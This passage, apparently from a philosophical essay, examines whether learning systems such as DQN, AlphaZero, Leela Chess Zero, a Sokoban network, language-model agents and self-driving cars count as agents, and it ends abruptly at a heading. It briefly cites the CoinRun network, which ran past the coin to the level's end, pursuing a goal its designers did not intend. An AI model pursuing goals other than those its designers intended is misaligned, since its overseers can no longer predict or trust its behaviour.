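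Popa doesn't accept the conclusion. She grants such programs a minimal form of agency and says that pursuing one's own goals distinguishes more advanced agents, such as adult humans. Rehak (2025) goes further in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, arguing that AI systems get their "intentions" from outside and therefore have no agency in any meaningful sense. When a system doesn't serve its purpose, its operators modify it, which he takes as a further sign that it is a tool.

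One can reply, as with DQN's game score, that animals didn't choose their goals either, since evolution supplied them. Popa answers that natural selection only looks like design, while the designers of an AI system literally have a purpose in mind. That is true, but it doesn't follow that the purpose belongs only to the designers. Shepherds bred sheepdogs to herd because they wanted their flocks moved. A young sheepdog that rounds up ducks in a park is pursuing its own goal, even though the breeders' goal explains how it came to have one.

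The second premise also treats choosing a reward as if it were choosing a goal. The CoinRun network, which ran past the coin to the end of the level, shows that the two can differ. Popa would probably call this a malfunction. She says that a Mars rover that learns to explore and then falls into a hole has failed at the goal its designers gave it, so they should design the next one better. This is a sensible way to decide who should fix the rover, but anyone who used the designers' goal to predict the CoinRun network's behavior would expect it to turn back for the coin. Chan and colleagues make a related point against the claim that designers control what their systems do. They distinguish agency from bugs because a system can reach a goal in an unforeseen way without any fault in its code.

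A goal that nobody chose isn't necessarily the network's own, however. The network may have no goal at all, only a tendency to move right. Someone who argues this can no longer claim that the network's goals are borrowed, and needs another reason to deny that it acts.

The first premise is doubtful too. A courier who delivers a parcel is acting, even though the customer chose the address. Someone might reply that the courier has made the goal his own, because he wants his wages and could refuse the job. But then the courier differs from the machine in his wants and decisions, not in who first set the goal.

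Much of the argument's appeal comes from a worry about who gets blamed. Rehak warns that describing AI systems as agents draws attention away from the companies that build and use them. Chan and colleagues share this concern but distinguish agency from responsibility, since an employer can be liable for careless hiring even though the employee who caused the harm is an agent.

### The argument from mental states

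According to the standard theory in the philosophy of action, an action is behaviour that the agent's mental states cause in the right way. Popa illustrates it with someone who takes coffee from a cupboard because she wants a cup and believes that there is coffee inside. If the door swings open and the jar falls into her hands, she ends up with the coffee but hasn't taken it. The argument is:

1. A system acts only if its own beliefs, desires or intentions cause what it does.
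2. Present learning systems have no beliefs, desires or intentions.
3. Therefore no present learning system is an agent.

The theory was made for people and is much less plausible as an account of minimal agency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* notes that beings incapable of intentional action still seem to show genuine agency. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, finds that philosophers who start from human intentional action have trouble giving a positive account of simpler kinds. If a spider has no beliefs, the first premise implies that it doesn't act when it builds a web. Crediting the spider with very simple beliefs would avoid this conclusion, but it would also make it harder to deny such beliefs to a machine.

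Rehak defends a demanding notion of agency that requires an intention, an internal representation of the situation, the possibility of a different outcome, a conscious decision and, ultimately, responsibility. The last two go beyond minimal agency. He also objects that AI systems are deterministic apart from randomness that their developers built in. But if determinism ruled out agency, people might not be agents either, since physics may turn out to be deterministic. List's *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025) cites a survey in which almost 60 per cent of professional philosophers held that even free will is compatible with determinism.

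List's main reply is to the second premise. He defines a belief as a representation of what things are like, and a desire as a representation of a state to bring about or a ranking of such states. To find out whether a system has them, he asks whether we need them to explain what it does. This resembles Dennett's intentional stance, but List treats being explicable in this way as evidence of agency, not as what makes something an agent. Similarly, physicists believe in gravity because it explains how things move, but gravity would be real even if nobody had thought of the explanation.

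One objection is that language models give different answers to different users, which suggests that no stable beliefs lie behind the answers. List replies with Levinstein and Herrmann's argument that training a model to predict text may give it internal states that work as beliefs, because an accurate picture of the world helps with prediction. He also cites Gurnee and Tegmark, who in 2023 found individual units inside language models that reliably encoded places and dates. Their finding is evidence against Rehak's claim that such systems have no internal representations, and so are the rough maps that Arghal and colleagues found in a model solving mazes.

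A representation that has no effect on the output wouldn't be a belief in the relevant sense. List's account of control suggests a way to check for such an effect. A state makes the difference to an action if the system would not have acted that way without the state, and would also have done so with the state in other similar circumstances. Experimenters can test this in a machine by altering the state and watching what changes. Arghal and colleagues tried this with the maze maps, but the results were inconclusive.

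One weakness of the comparison with gravity is that physicists accept gravity partly because they have no better explanation, while engineers already have a complete description of a program in its code. List answers that descriptions at different levels don't compete, just as the different accounts of MENACE don't. This seems right, but the strength of the evidence then depends on how much the description in terms of beliefs adds. It adds nothing to "heats when cold" for a thermostat, but it may add a great deal for a system that uses the same information in many tasks with different aims.

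### Agency in degrees

The three arguments and most of the replies assume that there is one line to draw. Chan and colleagues don't draw one. Researchers in different fields use the word "agency" so differently, they argue, that it is more useful to list characteristics that make an algorithmic system more agentic:

1. Underspecification: it can reach a goal without instructions on how to do so.
2. Directness of impact: its actions affect the world without a person in between.
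3. Goal-directedness: it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a measurable objective.
4. Long-term planning: it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predicts far ahead.

Chan and colleagues give the example of a literature review. Someone using a search engine has to think of the queries, choose what to read and write the review. A more agentic system would need only the subject. The user would have less work but also less say in which papers the system treats as relevant. Many factory robots run for long periods without an operator, but Chan and colleagues don't consider them agents, because the robots work in a closed setting and affect only the product.

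Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, gives each system a profile on five dimensions, most of which have a minimal and a high level.

Goal-directedness is minimal if the system seeks certain states in many situations and maintains them despite disturbances. It is high if the system also represents possible outcomes and which actions lead to them, and chooses by comparing the outcomes' expected value. Autonomy is minimal if the system starts its own behaviour, and high if it also relies mainly on what it has learned and can develop goals that its designer didn't give it.

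A system has no efficacy if it only informs a person who then acts. Its efficacy is low if it acts under a person's supervision or only in a virtual world, and high if it acts on the physical world without help. Planning begins with a learned sensitivity to instrumental value, an idea Dung takes from Butlin, and increases the further ahead the system can plan. Intentionality is acting for reasons. Dung says a system can do this if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and endorse or revise them.

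The table applies these definitions to an image classifier such as AlexNet, to DQN, and to a language-model agent whose model was trained with rewards on long tasks.

| Dimension | Image classifier | DQN playing Atari | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | None, or barely minimal | Minimal | Minimal, perhaps high |
| Autonomy | None | Minimal | Minimal once it is running |
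| Efficacy | None | Low, in a virtual world | Low if supervised, otherwise higher |
| Planning | None | Minimal | More than minimal |
| Intentionality | None | None | Disputed |

DQN has only minimal goal-directedness because it learns the value of moves, not of the situations they lead to. A language-model agent can write out several options and compare their likely results, which looks like high-level goal-directedness if the comparison determines what it does. It can also state its reasons and revise them when someone criticises them. It is less clear whether it has beliefs. Dung adopts a strict account of belief, which requires a system to be able to combine a piece of information with various other pieces and with various motives, and to adjust it in light of new evidence.

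Dung says that ChatGPT lacks autonomy because it does nothing until someone prompts it, while game-playing systems act continuously without prompts. But someone also has to start the game, and a language-model agent, once given a task, may continue for hundreds of steps without further input from the user. The difference between prompting a system and starting a game therefore can't matter very much.

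Dung allows an overall ranking only when one system scores at least as high as another on every dimension and higher on at least one. By the scores in the table, DQN has more agency than the image classifier. Pairs that don't meet this condition can't be ranked. A person with locked-in syndrome, who can move only her eyes, has almost no efficacy but far exceeds any robot vacuum cleaner in planning and in acting for reasons. It would be silly to ask which of them has more agency in total, because each scores higher than the other on some dimension.

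### Does a profile replace the yes-or-no question?

Dung's profile still gives a yes-or-no answer to whether a system is an agent, based only on the first dimension, goal-directedness. Dung holds that a system without minimal goal-directedness scores zero on everything else and is not an agent. A robot that moves entirely at random, for example, could start its own behaviour and have large effects on the world, but these would serve no purpose. The other four dimensions describe what kind of agent a system is.

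Dung's test for minimal goal-directedness is whether ascribing goals to a system helps to predict, understand or control it, so the thermostat is again a borderline case.

The image classifier is a borderline case for a different reason. Dung denies that a pocket calculator has the goal of calculating correctly, because it doesn't keep seeking or maintaining any state. The same seems true of AlexNet. But he also says that we can best predict the behaviour of a sufficiently complex language model by ascribing to it the goal of predicting text accurately. If that is a goal, it is hard to see why labelling pictures accurately isn't one. The profile doesn't resolve this, because its first entry depends on whether the classifier has a goal.

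A profile does help locate some of the disagreement about the stricter arguments. Someone who accepts the argument from mental states in effect requires a score on intentionality. The argument from borrowed goals roughly amounts to requiring high autonomy, which includes developing goals that the designer didn't supply. The argument from life has no place in the profile. Dung wants an account that is neutral about where a system came from and what it is made of, and none of his dimensions covers whether the system maintains itself, which Barandiaran and colleagues would say is the main thing.

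Many practical decisions don't require knowing whether a system is an agent. For example, a hospital deciding how closely to supervise a program needs to know whether the program can change a prescription without a doctor's approval, which is a matter of efficacy.

### Do the lists agree?

Researchers who divide agency into several dimensions don't all use the same number. Lassiter and Bent use five in their 2026 compendium of ways to measure agents. In *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Wissuchek and Zschech (2025) use four conditions drawn from Floridi and Sanders and from Barandiaran and colleagues.

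| Feature | Dung | Chan and colleagues | Lassiter and Bent | Wissuchek and Zschech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuing goals | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Working without a person's help | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Learning | Within other dimensions | No | Yes | Yes |
| Planning far ahead | Yes | Yes | Partly, as coherence over time | No |
| Acting for reasons | Yes | No | No | No |
| Finding its own means | No | Yes | No | No |

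All four lists include goals and some kind of independence, but they differ on the other criteria and partly on what independence means. Dung says that a language model without tools lacks even minimal autonomy, because it waits for a prompt. Wissuchek and Zschech say that large models show autonomy because they produce their answers without step-by-step guidance. They conclude that systems based on such models have the highest level of agency so far, ahead of reinforcement learners. Dung's profile would put a plain chatbot below DQN, a reinforcement learner, on autonomy, efficacy and probably planning.

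A condition for agency can also change meaning from one list to another, as normativity does. For Barandiaran and colleagues, it means that a system's norms arise from its own need to keep itself going, which excludes every learning system now in use. Wissuchek and Zschech keep the word but require only that specific goals guide the system's behaviour, whoever set them, and hardly any learning system fails to meet that condition.

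The compendium also shows how easily measures of agency become measures of skill. A navigation measure that Lassiter and Bent report gives each failed trip a score of 0 and each successful trip the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the route taken, then averages the scores. A robot that takes a 20-metre route to one target when the shortest is 10 metres, and fails to reach another, scores (0.5 + 0)/2 = 0.25. This is a good way to compare two robots, but a low score doesn't show that a robot was any less of an agent, because it may have been looking for the second target just as hard as for the first.

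*Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (Ranisch and Salloch, 2026) mentions both Dung's five dimensions and Floridi and Sanders's three criteria without choosing between them. It also reports that some writers use "AI agent" and "agentic AI" interchangeably, while others reserve "agentic AI" for a network of agents that work together. Saying that one system is "more agentic" than another therefore means little unless the reader knows which list the speaker is using.

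## Game-playing systems

Chess is a good place to compare the tests of agency because programs that work in completely different ways can play the same move. Suppose White has a king on f6 and a rook on g1, Black has only a king on h8, and it is White's turn. The best move is king to f7. It captures nothing and gives no check, and it is good only because it forces Black's king to h7, where White can checkmate it by moving the rook to h1. Moving the rook to g7 instead would lead to a draw by stalemate, because Black would have no legal move but would not be in check.

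Four kinds of program could find the chess move king to f7: an endgame table, a hand-written search program, a network trained on another engine's evaluations, and a program that learned by playing against itself.

### Looking up the answer

An endgame table gives the result under best play and the number of moves to checkmate for every position with certain pieces. The program that builds it starts from the positions where Black is checkmated and works backwards. If White can move to one of these, White wins in one move. If all of Black's legal moves lead to positions that White wins, the position is lost for Black. In the example, White wins in one move once the black king is on h7. The position after king to f7 is therefore lost for Black, and the starting position is a win in two. A program plays by looking up the positions it could move to and picking the one with the fastest win.

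Butlin would not count a program that plays from an endgame table as an agent, because the program has learned nothing. But computing the table by working backwards from the end of the game is much like Q-learning, which also values an early move for what it leads to. A Q-learner that practised the same endgame for long enough against a perfect opponent would end up with a table that gives the same moves. On the instrumental view, only the Q-learner acts, because it got its values from experience, while the endgame table's values came from rules that a programmer supplied.

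Suppose the rules changed so that stalemate counted as a win for the player who caused it. Rook to g7 would then win at once, but the table would still give king to f7 until someone rebuilt it, so the table fails the causal test.

The three-piece chess endgame table passes the best-explanation test. The pieces can stand on the board in 64 × 63 × 62 = 249,984 ways (some of them illegal), and "it is trying to give checkmate quickly" predicts the table's move in every position that White can win. The table could also be described by the short program that built it, but that program picks moves by how soon they lead to checkmate, so this description still largely includes the goal. Programmers have built complete tables for endgames with up to seven pieces, so defenders of behavioural tests can't dismiss this example as impossible to build, as they sometimes do with the giant lookup table.

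### Searching without learning

A hand-written search program tries each legal move from the current position, then each reply, and so on to a certain depth. It then scores the resulting positions with rules that people wrote, such as 1 point for a pawn, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. The program assumes that the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program, and picks the move with the best worst-case score.

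Alpha-beta search saves time by skipping lines of play that can't affect the choice of move. Suppose the program has found that move A leaves it at least 1 point ahead. It then considers move B and finds that the first opposing reply it checks leaves it 3 points behind. It can reject B without checking the other replies, because B is already worse than A. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, all strong chess programs before AlphaZero relied on alpha-beta search with hand-made rules. The best known of these programs is IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

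In the example, the program must look three moves ahead, counting both players' moves, to find the checkmate. It then plays king to f7 because that move makes the checkmate possible, which it works out during the game. Butlin still does not count the program as an agent, because he excludes all planners whose model of the environment comes from a programmer.

The causal test is harder to apply. The program keeps the rules of chess separate from the search, so changing the one line that scores stalemate makes it play rook to g7. This may be a fair test even though the edit arguably creates a different program, because Kenton and colleagues require a system to adapt only to changes it has information about, and a chess program has information about a new rule only if someone enters it. If the program reads the rules from a file before each game, its code doesn't have to change. Whether it passes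 then depends on whether the file counts as part of the program or as an input.

### Chess without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a network could play chess if it only learned another engine's judgements. They had Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine, estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in each position from 10 million games on the website Lichess, which gave 15.3 billion estimates. They then trained transformers with up to 270 million parameters to predict which of 128 ranges each estimate fell into. To choose a move, a program runs the network once for every legal move and plays the move with the highest predicted chance of winning, without examining the opponent's replies.

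The largest network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Against other programs it reached only 2299, while Stockfish, given the same time per move as when it produced the estimates, reached 2713. To explain the network's lower rating against programs, Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost games while programs play on, that programs punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely, and that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable. Memorisation doesn't explain the network's strength, because it solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 chess puzzles and only 1.33 per cent of their starting positions had appeared in its training data.

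The network had a weakness in won positions. Whenever Stockfish found a forced checkmate, however distant, the training data recorded a 100 per cent chance of winning. In the example, a quiet move such as rook to g2 also keeps a forced win, so it would probably get the same label as king to f7, and the labels would not favour the faster win. Ruoss and colleagues report that the network sometimes switched between winning plans and failed to win at all. For games on Lichess, they therefore added a rule that if the network gave its top five moves more than a 99 per cent chance of winning, and Stockfish's evaluation agreed, the program played the one Stockfish rated highest. The program that earned the grandmaster rating therefore used Stockfish's search as well as the network in clearly won positions.

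On the instrumental view, this network is another supervised copy. Stockfish labelled bad moves as well as good ones, so the labels contain a lot of information about where moves lead. But the training rewarded accurate estimates, not wins, and the network would play to lose if the program picked the move with the lowest estimate. It also fails the causal test, because it could adapt to a changed rule only with new labels from a version of Stockfish that followed that rule. "It wants to win" predicts most of its moves well, but not its aimless moves in won endgames, which fit the description "it picks any move with the highest estimate" better.

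### AlphaGo and AlphaZero

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had three main parts. A policy network gave each legal move a probability, so the program could concentrate on promising moves. A value network estimated the chance of winning from a position, so the program didn't have to play every line to the end. A tree search used both networks to look ahead and choose a move.

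DeepMind first trained the policy network to imitate strong human players, using their games. It then improved a copy of the network through reinforcement learning, by having it play against earlier versions of itself. The value network learned by supervised learning to predict the winners of games played by the improved copy. The search was hand-written. In matches, it used suggestions from the original policy network, which worked better there than the improved copy, perhaps because its suggestions were more varied.

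AlphaZero did without human games. As *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes, it started from random play with only the rules, and within 24 hours it played chess, shogi and Go at a superhuman level. One network supplies both the move probabilities and the value of a position. The search runs many simulated lines of play, and at each point it follows the move with the highest score:

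score(a) = Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the average value of the positions that move a has led to so far, and P(a) is the probability the network assigns to move a. N is the number of simulations that have passed through the current position, N(a) is the number that then took move a, and c is a constant. The second term favours moves that the network rates highly and moves that the search has seldom tried.

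Suppose there are two legal moves, A and B, and c is 1. The network gives A a probability of 0.8 and B 0.2. After 16 simulations, A has had 12 simulations with an average value of 0.50, and B has had 4 with an average of 0.60. The score for A is 0.50 + 0.8 × 4/13 ≈ 0.75, and the score for B is 0.60 + 0.2 × 4/5 = 0.76, so the search tries B next. If B keeps doing well, it might end up with 300 of 400 simulations. The program would then usually play B, although the network gave A a higher probability.

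Training moves the network's probabilities towards the search's results, here 25 per cent for A and 75 per cent for B, and its estimate of each position towards the final result of the game. These targets come from the program's own search and its own wins and losses, so a move becomes more likely because of what followed it. AlphaZero therefore passes Butlin's test, even though each correction resembles supervised learning in having a definite target.

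Ruoss and colleagues measured what search adds by running a tournament with and without it.

| Player | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, move probabilities only | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, position values only | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero with 400 simulations per move | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Supervised network, 270 million parameters | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds per legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |

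Search raised AlphaZero's rating 478 points above that of the stronger of its versions without search, which gives it an expected score of about 94 per cent against that version. Ruoss and colleagues warn that the players differ in their inputs and training, so small rating gaps mean little. Still, a network trained by supervised learning beat AlphaZero's network when neither used search, so playing strength does not reliably show how a system learned.

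If stalemating the opponent became a win in chess, a trained AlphaZero could partly adapt without retraining. Its search applies the rules to simulated moves, so given the new rule, it would score a stalemating move as a win as soon as it tried one. The network would still give a low probability to stalemating moves it had learned to avoid, until someone retrained it.

| System | Instrumental view | Causal test | Best explanation |
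|---|---|---|---|
| Endgame table | No | No | Agent, in the endgames it covers |
| Hand-written search | No | Yes, if the rules count as an input | Agent |
| Supervised network | No | No | Agent, except in some won positions |
| AlphaZero with search | Yes | Partly, through its search | Agent |

The tests do not fully agree on any of the first three systems. An opponent who wants to predict the next move has good reason to use the last column, because the same assumption works against all four programs. Someone who plans to change the rules needs the middle column. The instrumental view explains how each program came to play as it does, but it attributes the play of the first three to Stockfish or to the programmers.

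### Look-ahead inside a chess network

A network that plays without a search program might look ahead internally. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied its policy network alone, which has 109 million parameters and keeps a separate set of internal values for each square of the board. They chose 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker version did not. In one, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn takes it, and a rook checkmates on h4. A player has to consider the third move, the checkmate, to choose the first for the right reason.

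Jenner and colleagues tested this by activation patching. They changed a small detail of the board that affected which move was best, ran the network on the changed board, and copied its internal values for one square into a run on the original board. If this lowers the probability the network gives to the right move, the network was using information stored at that square. Replacing the values for the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13. Replacing the values for the most sensitive other square in each puzzle, excluding the changed square and the square of the first move, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50 per cent to about 37.

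They also found a part of the network that often passes information from the square of the third move to the square of the first. Setting one number in this part to zero, out of about 1.5 million like it, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of puzzles. A simple probe could read the third move from the network's internal values with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for a network with random parameters.

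The interventions are good evidence that later moves influence the first one in these puzzles. They don't show that the network compares several plans, and Jenner and colleagues deliberately chose positions where looking ahead was likely. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the work and found that Leela's network can process positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line, though this varies greatly with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines puzzles that Leela gets wrong and argues that learned preferences can override look-ahead in the choice of move.

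The version of Leela in Jenner and colleagues' study is a difficult case for the instrumental view. Its developers trained it by supervised learning on an earlier version's searches, so by Butlin's criteria it is a copy and not an agent, yet it seems to choose a sacrifice partly because of the move that follows. Butlin anticipated a similar case, writing that a language model might learn to look at which words could follow, but that this wouldn't be agency if it served only to predict the next word. He could likewise say that Leela's network looks ahead only to match the earlier version's searches.

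That answer is consistent, but it makes the discovery irrelevant to whether the network acts, which is hard to accept. On the other hand, anyone who thinks that looking ahead is enough for agency would have to count Deep Blue as an agent too, since it was explicitly programmed to look ahead.

### Plans in a Sokoban player

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. The player can't pull them, so pushing a box into the wrong corner may make the level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game from rewards. Like DQN, the network is model-free, but it runs several rounds of internal computation before each move. The researchers define planning as forming plans, evaluating them by predicting their consequences, and being influenced by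 them when acting.

The experimenters first trained probes to predict, from the network's activity at each square of the maze, the direction from which the player would next step onto that square and the direction in which a box would next leave it. Together, the predictions formed connected routes that grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The network sometimes replaced a blocked route with a longer one. The routes became more accurate when the experimenters made the player stand still for the first five steps.

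To test whether the routes guide the player, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The network normally takes the short route. They altered its activity, one of its three layers at a time, to put the probes' code for "never" on the short route and the code for a direction leading to the long route at the start of the long route. The table gives the percentage of levels that the player then solved by the long route, and the percentage after random alterations of similar size.

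| Layer | Player's own route | Random alteration | Route of a box | Random alteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The random results varied widely, but the probes' directions worked better on average in every case. This is stronger evidence than Arghal and colleagues' maze maps, because changing the plan in one layer changed what the player did over a whole level. The evidence is weakest for the second requirement, that the network evaluates its plans, and consists mainly of examples in which it seems to reject one. The network's layout also matches the grid of the maze, which may make planning unusually easy to learn and to find.

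Butlin already counts this player as an agent because it learned from rewards over whole episodes. The experiment suggests that it can also act for reasons, which he reserved for systems that search with a model, even though nobody gave it a model. Bush and colleagues also show examples in which the network plans in levels where walls appear and disappear, which never happened in training. These examples bear on the causal test because they show that the network can adapt to some changes in what its moves achieve, as long as the changes are visible on the board.

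### ARC-AGI-3 and what counts as the player

AlphaZero needs a new network for each game, whereas general-purpose language models can now play games that nobody has explained to them. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the controls and the goal. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, a system's score on each level is (human actions / AI actions)², capped at 1, so a system that takes 20 actions where the human baseline is 10 gets 25 per cent. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1 per cent.

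This is close to a causal test. The same control can have different effects in different games, so a system with fixed habits would fail most of them. To score well, a system has to discover what its actions do and choose accordingly, and language models do this without changing their parameters. How far this ability extends is less certain. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent in July 2026, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that, in a private set of puzzle games, it did worse than its predecessor on those that combined rules in less familiar ways.

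In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7 or 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness, the program that shows the model the game, carries out its moves and controls what it sees later. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the lower score came with the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The higher score came with the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. EconoTimes (2026) still gave the same figures in late October.

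| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Leela's network can choose a chess move from the board because the position shows nearly everything that matters. In ARC-AGI-3, the screen doesn't show what a control did ten moves ago, so a model that kept nothing from one move to the next could hardly play. The smallest system that can play these games is therefore a model with some kind of memory. The two harnesses supply different amounts of memory, so how well the model plays depends on which one it uses. Both combinations still count as players, just as a person who has to rely on a notebook is still playing, even if she plays worse than someone who can remember her own reasoning.

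On the instrumental view, the choice of harness doesn't affect whether a system counts as an agent, because the model's training was the same. It can affect the result of the causal test, because a system with a better memory can adapt to more changes. ARC Prize interprets the scores separately, using the Standard harness to compare models under the same conditions and the Provider Adapter to show what a model can do with the features its developer designed for it.

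Some harnesses supply much of the skill needed to play a game. The Decoder reports that in a test with Duke University, an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 97.1 per cent on a known game with a hand-made harness and 0 per cent on an unfamiliar game. Much of the skill in the first game presumably came from the people who wrote the harness. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, similarly rejects harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark but accepts general settings that are open to every user.

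ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness that let it write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, others to handle combat and moving patrols, and another to compare its predictions with what happened. The route-finding program searches without learning, much as Deep Blue did, but the system built its model of the environment from its own play. Butlin's reason for excluding planners therefore no longer applies to Astra and its tools taken together.

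## Self-driving cars

A self-driving car is harder to classify than a chess program. It usually runs several programs built in different ways, and its success depends on how other drivers respond to it.

### The parts of a driving system

In the traditional design, the modular pipeline, each program passes its results to the next.

| Part | Receives | Produces | How engineers usually make it |
|---|---|---|---|
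| Perception | Camera images, laser and radar readings, often a map | Positions, speeds and types of nearby objects | Supervised learning from labelled scenes |
| Prediction | The objects and their recent movements | Likely paths of other road users over the next few seconds | Self-supervised learning from recorded traffic, which shows what each road user did next |
| Route planning | Map, position and destination | A sequence of roads | Hand-written search |
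| Motion planning | Route, objects and predicted paths | A path and speed for the next few seconds | Search with hand-written costs, or a learned policy |
| Control | The planned path and the car's actual movement | Steering, acceleration and braking | A feedback formula that engineers tune |

Suppose a parked van blocks the lane and a cyclist is approaching it. The perception system locates both, and the prediction system estimates a 90 per cent probability that the cyclist will swing out around the van. The motion planner compares overtaking now with waiting, and selects waiting. The controller brakes gently, and steers slightly to the right if a gust of wind pushes the car 10 centimetres to the left.

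None of these parts is a strong candidate for agency by itself. The perception system labels what is in view, as AlexNet labels pictures. The prediction system continues a recording of traffic, much as a language model continues a text. The route planner searches a map that someone gave it, and the controller regulates the car's position as a thermostat regulates a room's temperature.

The whole car could be an agent even if none of its parts is, just as a mouse looks for cheese although none of its cells does. An observer can predict what the car will do at most junctions by assuming that it is trying to reach the station without hitting anything. That goal belongs to the whole car, not to the program that recognises cyclists.

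On the instrumental view, whether a self-driving car counts as an agent depends on how engineers connect its parts. Butlin excludes systems that only predict and planners that are given a model, but accepts R-Max, which learns its own model. A self-driving pipeline works like R-Max if its prediction program has learned how other drivers respond to the car's own moves and its planner uses those predictions. If the program predicts the same paths whatever the car does, the car has learned nothing about the effects of its moves, and its ability to plan ahead comes entirely from the programmers.

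Unlike R-Max, the car's prediction program learned from records of people's driving. Butlin similarly accepts a chatbot's next-word training as its model, so this difference probably doesn't disqualify the car.

### Learning from human drivers

An end-to-end system replaces most of the pipeline with one network that turns sensor readings directly into driving commands. An early example is ALVINN, a small network that Dean Pomerleau presented in 1989 at Carnegie Mellon University. It took in a coarse video image of the road and picked a steering direction. Pomerleau first trained it on simulated roads and later on a person's steering. To keep small steering errors from compounding, he added shifted versions of the images, each paired with the steering that would bring the vehicle back to the middle.

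Tesla moved to this design much later. Fortune (2025) reports that Tesla replaced hand-written driving rules with an end-to-end network during 2024, first in cities and then, at the end of September, on highways. According to wallstreetcn's *Tesla's AI Head Reveals for the First Time the Methodology Behind FSD* (2025), the company considers separate programs for perception, prediction and planning cumbersome and limiting. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reports that Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, thinks an end-to-end network can learn subtle value judgments. For example, it can learn from drivers' behaviour how far a car may cross the centre line to avoid a pothole, which an engineer would otherwise have to decide when writing the rules.

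"End-to-end" describes a network's inputs and outputs, not how it learned. On the instrumental view, a network that learned only by imitation is a supervised copy of human drivers, and its skill at looking ahead comes from them. If engineers then trained it with rewards for whole drives, it could be an agent, even with the same inputs and outputs.

### Learning to drive by self-play

A program can also learn by driving among copies of itself. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes training in a simulator called Gigaflow, where a single network of six million parameters controls up to 150 cars, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians in each simulated town. Each one is rewarded for reaching its destination and penalized for collisions, running red lights and harsh acceleration. The reward and penalty weights vary at random, so some drivers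 are cautious and a few will drive against traffic. A driver can observe the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles but not their destinations or weights.

Training covered 1.6 billion kilometres, about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. At the stated price of under 5 dollars per million kilometres, that comes to less than 8,000 dollars. The network received no data from human drivers.

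It then beat the best earlier systems on the CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax benchmarks, although engineers had built each of those systems for just one benchmark. It had 15 collisions in 1,118 nuPlan scenarios and 187 in 44,097 Waymax scenarios. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed all of these collisions and judged that only five were both the network's fault and avoidable. In many of the others, a simulated car swerved into the network's car or the scenario began with a collision under way.

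In another test, all the vehicles ran on the same network with weights that favoured safety. They averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents. Human drivers in the United States average about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash, but the comparison is weak because the simulated drivers all share one policy and none of them has to recognise a pedestrian in a camera image. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) reports that an attempt to reproduce the results with different software and a modified training process did not reach the same performance.

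Of the three designs, the self-play network is most clearly an agent on the instrumental view. It learned from rewards that came long after the actions that led to them. When the experimenters blocked the road 156 metres ahead, it took another route, although it contains no search program.

Self-play can also be combined with imitation. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) trains a network on camera-like images in self-play traffic, using a method based on DAgger, an imitation-learning algorithm, instead of reinforcement learning. If Butlin is right, the Gigaflow network is an agent and this one isn't, even though both learned to drive among copies of themselves.

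### What the cars on the road use

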